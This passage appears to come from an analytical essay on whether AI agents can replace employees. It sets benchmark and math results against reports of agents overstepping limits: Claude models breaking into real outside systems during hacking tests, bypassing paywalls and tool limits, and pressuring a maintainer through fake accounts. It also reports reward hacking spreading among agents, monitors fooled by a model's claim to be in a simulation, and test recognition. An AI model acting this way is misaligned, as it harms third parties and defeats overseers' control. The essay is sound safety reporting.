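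AI has also contributed to mathematical results that a system limited to repeating what people had written couldn't have produced. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. GPT-6 Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Part of that bound had stood for more than 80 years.

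| Prediction | What happened | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI will need more moves than people to learn a new game (ARC Prize, before ARC-AGI-3) | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Learning in work without fixed rules |
| Text can't teach a model that a phone moves with the table (LeCun, 2022) | Models learned it | Visual work and robots |
| Language models can't find anything new (a common claim) | GPT-6 Astra helped prove new results about primes | Choosing which problems are worth solving |
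| Models won't learn a post as well as a person until about 2032 (Patel, 2025) | Better memory, but no agent has done it | Nearly all of it |

These results are a reason to be cautious about saying that language models will never do something, but they are weaker evidence that agents will soon hold jobs. A model beat the first ARC test in December 2024, yet ten months later the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. A puzzle or a proof has a definite answer, and the model is given everything it needs to find it. The critics' predictions that have not yet been proven wrong are mostly about work that has no definite answer and requires information the model isn't given.

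### Karpathy's decade and the survey of researchers

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that it would take about ten years to build agents that an employer would give the work of an employee or intern. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. Companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy said it would be the decade of agents, which many people took as a rebuke to the industry.

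Karpathy's ten-year estimate covered the whole list, and some of it took much less time. By February 2026 he was saying that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have since. Computer use has also improved quickly, though agents still fail most long tasks. Memory has improved least. His estimate could still be right about agents that replace employees, even though programmers handed over most of their typing sooner than he expected.

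The survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, is older still. The association published it in March 2025, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. The result is good evidence that AI researchers were sceptical in early 2025, but little evidence of what they would answer now. The experiments on memory are a better guide to what agents lack.

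### From simple errors to poor judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. He finds that the model's shortcomings are harder to describe now that simple errors and invented facts are no longer their usual cause.

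Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The model gathered what survives of the course and built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors. He thought the work would have taken people months.

But the first version was an accurate, joyless 15-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model found none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

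Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales staff which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan in a semester. He stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor product. He thought he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week.

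An employer could save a lot with an agent that needs only a few hours of a person's time each week, spent noticing what the agent had missed. Larger models may get better at this, as they have at almost everything else, but it takes taste, which is hard to grade and so hard to train. Patel's editors picked up that kind of taste by working with him for months. Dwarkesh Podcast raised the possibility that such experience has diminishing returns, since a model would learn from the first thousand AI consultants most of what it could learn from a million. A reader replied that many jobs involve many different unusual cases, and that an agent has to handle those too before it can replace the person rather than just help.

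## Do more capable agents stay within their instructions?

An agent that needs only a few hours of supervision a week has to be trustworthy the rest of the time. Most office jobs come with limits, such as when a clerk is allowed to see the payroll but not change it. Scaling doesn't reliably teach an agent to respect such limits. In most tests, newer models break rules less often than older ones, but much of the progress seems to come from training them to follow rules. One of the most capable models of 2026 behaved worse than several weaker ones.

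### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests the model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. The model is told about an invented company and instructed to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models taking these tests entered outsiders' real systems, which their instructions did not cover. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

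| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How its written reasoning explained the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library and entered a security company's database | They were simulated |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | They were a copy of the whole internet, until it realised they were real and stopped |
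| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and deleted user data at a company with nearly the same name as the invented one | They were real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's computer and read one person's details | They were part of the exercise |

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and considered them closer to operational failures. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up. One is biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

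Anthropic tested this by re-running Mythos 5 from the middle of its incident and altering the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

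The Opus 4.7 incident is more relevant to employers because the model had identified the company as real. It took the matching name and its access to the website as permission. In re-runs, only 1.5% of its reasoning questioned whether it was authorised. But when researchers asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. An accounts agent could make the same mistake with a folder that somebody forgot to lock.

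Opus 4.7 was less likely to engage with the real website when it was explicitly told not to access it. It went on to engage with the site in about 69% of unaltered re-runs. This fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. It fell to zero when the user's instructions forbade access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an agent may discover that the second statement is false.

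Agents also need a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. During that session, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into the outsider's computer.

Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also thinks they are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar incident with Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access for a hacking test. The model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press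 the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

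### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour that is closer to office work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local governments.

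IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case". Haiku 4.5 is a small model from an earlier generation, so these lapses aren't limited to the most capable agents.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, but an employer might still be held responsible for them. A clerk who needs a paywalled document usually asks whether the company will pay for it. An agent that gets around the paywall instead may have broken the law, and its supervisor will see only that it obtained the document.

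### Whether capability or training makes the difference

After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in two kinds of simulation. In one, a hacking exercise had no solution within the permitted limits. In the other, a model doing ordinary technical work, such as software or data engineering, couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in.

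| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Technical work: runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures don't consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the group, never tried to cross the boundary, but it took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise more often than Opus 4.6 did. The rates are probably much higher than an employer would see, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

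The history of Mythos 5 gives better evidence about the cause. Anthropic trained two versions. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic's employees found the second version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the impossible tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version and now considers that a mistake.

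In a later experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on the wider range averaged 2.8. The models had the same starting point, so the difference came from the tasks they were trained on, not their size. This counts against the strict reading of the scaling claim but is compatible with the broad one.

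The market may not reward caution, because an agent that stops to ask questions takes up its manager's time. An agent that continues without asking will seem more like a replacement for an employee, at least until it exceeds a limit.

Other evidence of improvement is encouraging but uneven. Newer models broke fewer rules in Princeton's reliability tests, though agents still failed a safety check in about a sixth of attempts on ShellBench. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, gives destructive-action rates of 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6 in one coding test. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, but a company whose agents produced 100,000 outputs a day could still have several such cases daily. Progress can also reverse, as when Mythos 5 showed more biased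 reasoning than the earlier Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reports substantial progress on older tests in which models resorted to blackmail. It now studies failures such as altering records and hiding code changes, which an employer would find harder to notice than blackmail.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether test recognition or better training explains the newer models' results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's hacking simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly noting that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such actions as failures anyway. Mythos 5 had given the same justification for harmful actions on the real internet.

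### How cheating spreads through a team

Some products, such as Devin Bots, already manage teams of agents, so one agent's bad habit could spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments whose design and predictions were registered in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tailoring code to the test and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

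Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, agents cheated more often if the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

Catching a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't.

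Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 64% to 21%. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above £10,000, and an invoice agent gets a £12,000 payment through by splitting it in two. If the payment system marks both halves as approved and other agents can read the log, they may start doing the same. The company would have to correct the log as well as the first agent, and preferably check payments before other agents could see them. Vaid similarly recommends hidden tests that code must pass before a system marks it as accepted.

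Starting over with a new agent also reduces cheating. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. But an employer that keeps wiping its agents' histories also loses much of what they have learned about the job.

These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and honest agents had no way to pass the test. Cheating also varied by problem and model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents did on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

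### Can training and monitoring handle the rest?

Anthropic thinks that current methods can probably fix the particular faults behind its incidents, and that flawed practice tasks are a major cause of bad behaviour. To test the second idea, it trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed reward hacking. In a simplified simulation based on an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models did so.

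This is good evidence that flawed practice can do harm, and that better practice should therefore help. But removing the flaws takes a lot of work. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it stopped all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Mechanize's plan to train agents in thousands of varied environments would require much more checking.

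Monitoring can stop some behavior that training fails to prevent. Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reads the record afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it, too, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from this monitor, it flagged about half.

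Anthropic's newest monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But the company built them after most of the incidents were discovered, so it's less clear how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. An employer would also want to know how often a monitor interrupts legitimate work, since someone has to deal with each interruption.

### What safety problems do to the supply of agents

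These problems have already slowed the labs. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, along with hacking tests of unreleased models. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

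OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, and Anthropic has removed that access from its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is sensible, but agents intended for work on real websites must then do more of their practice on imitations, which leave out some of what makes real work difficult.

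The strongest models don't always reach ordinary customers. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model for internal use didn't make it safe.

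These employees know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, and many would profit from selling them, so their fears deserve weight even though they aren't a measurement of risk. If the employees are right, better models may take longer to become products even if scaling keeps working. An accounts department could probably manage with a weaker model that stays within its limits. The delay would matter more for jobs that only the strongest agents can do, and those agents would also need access to more of an employer's systems.
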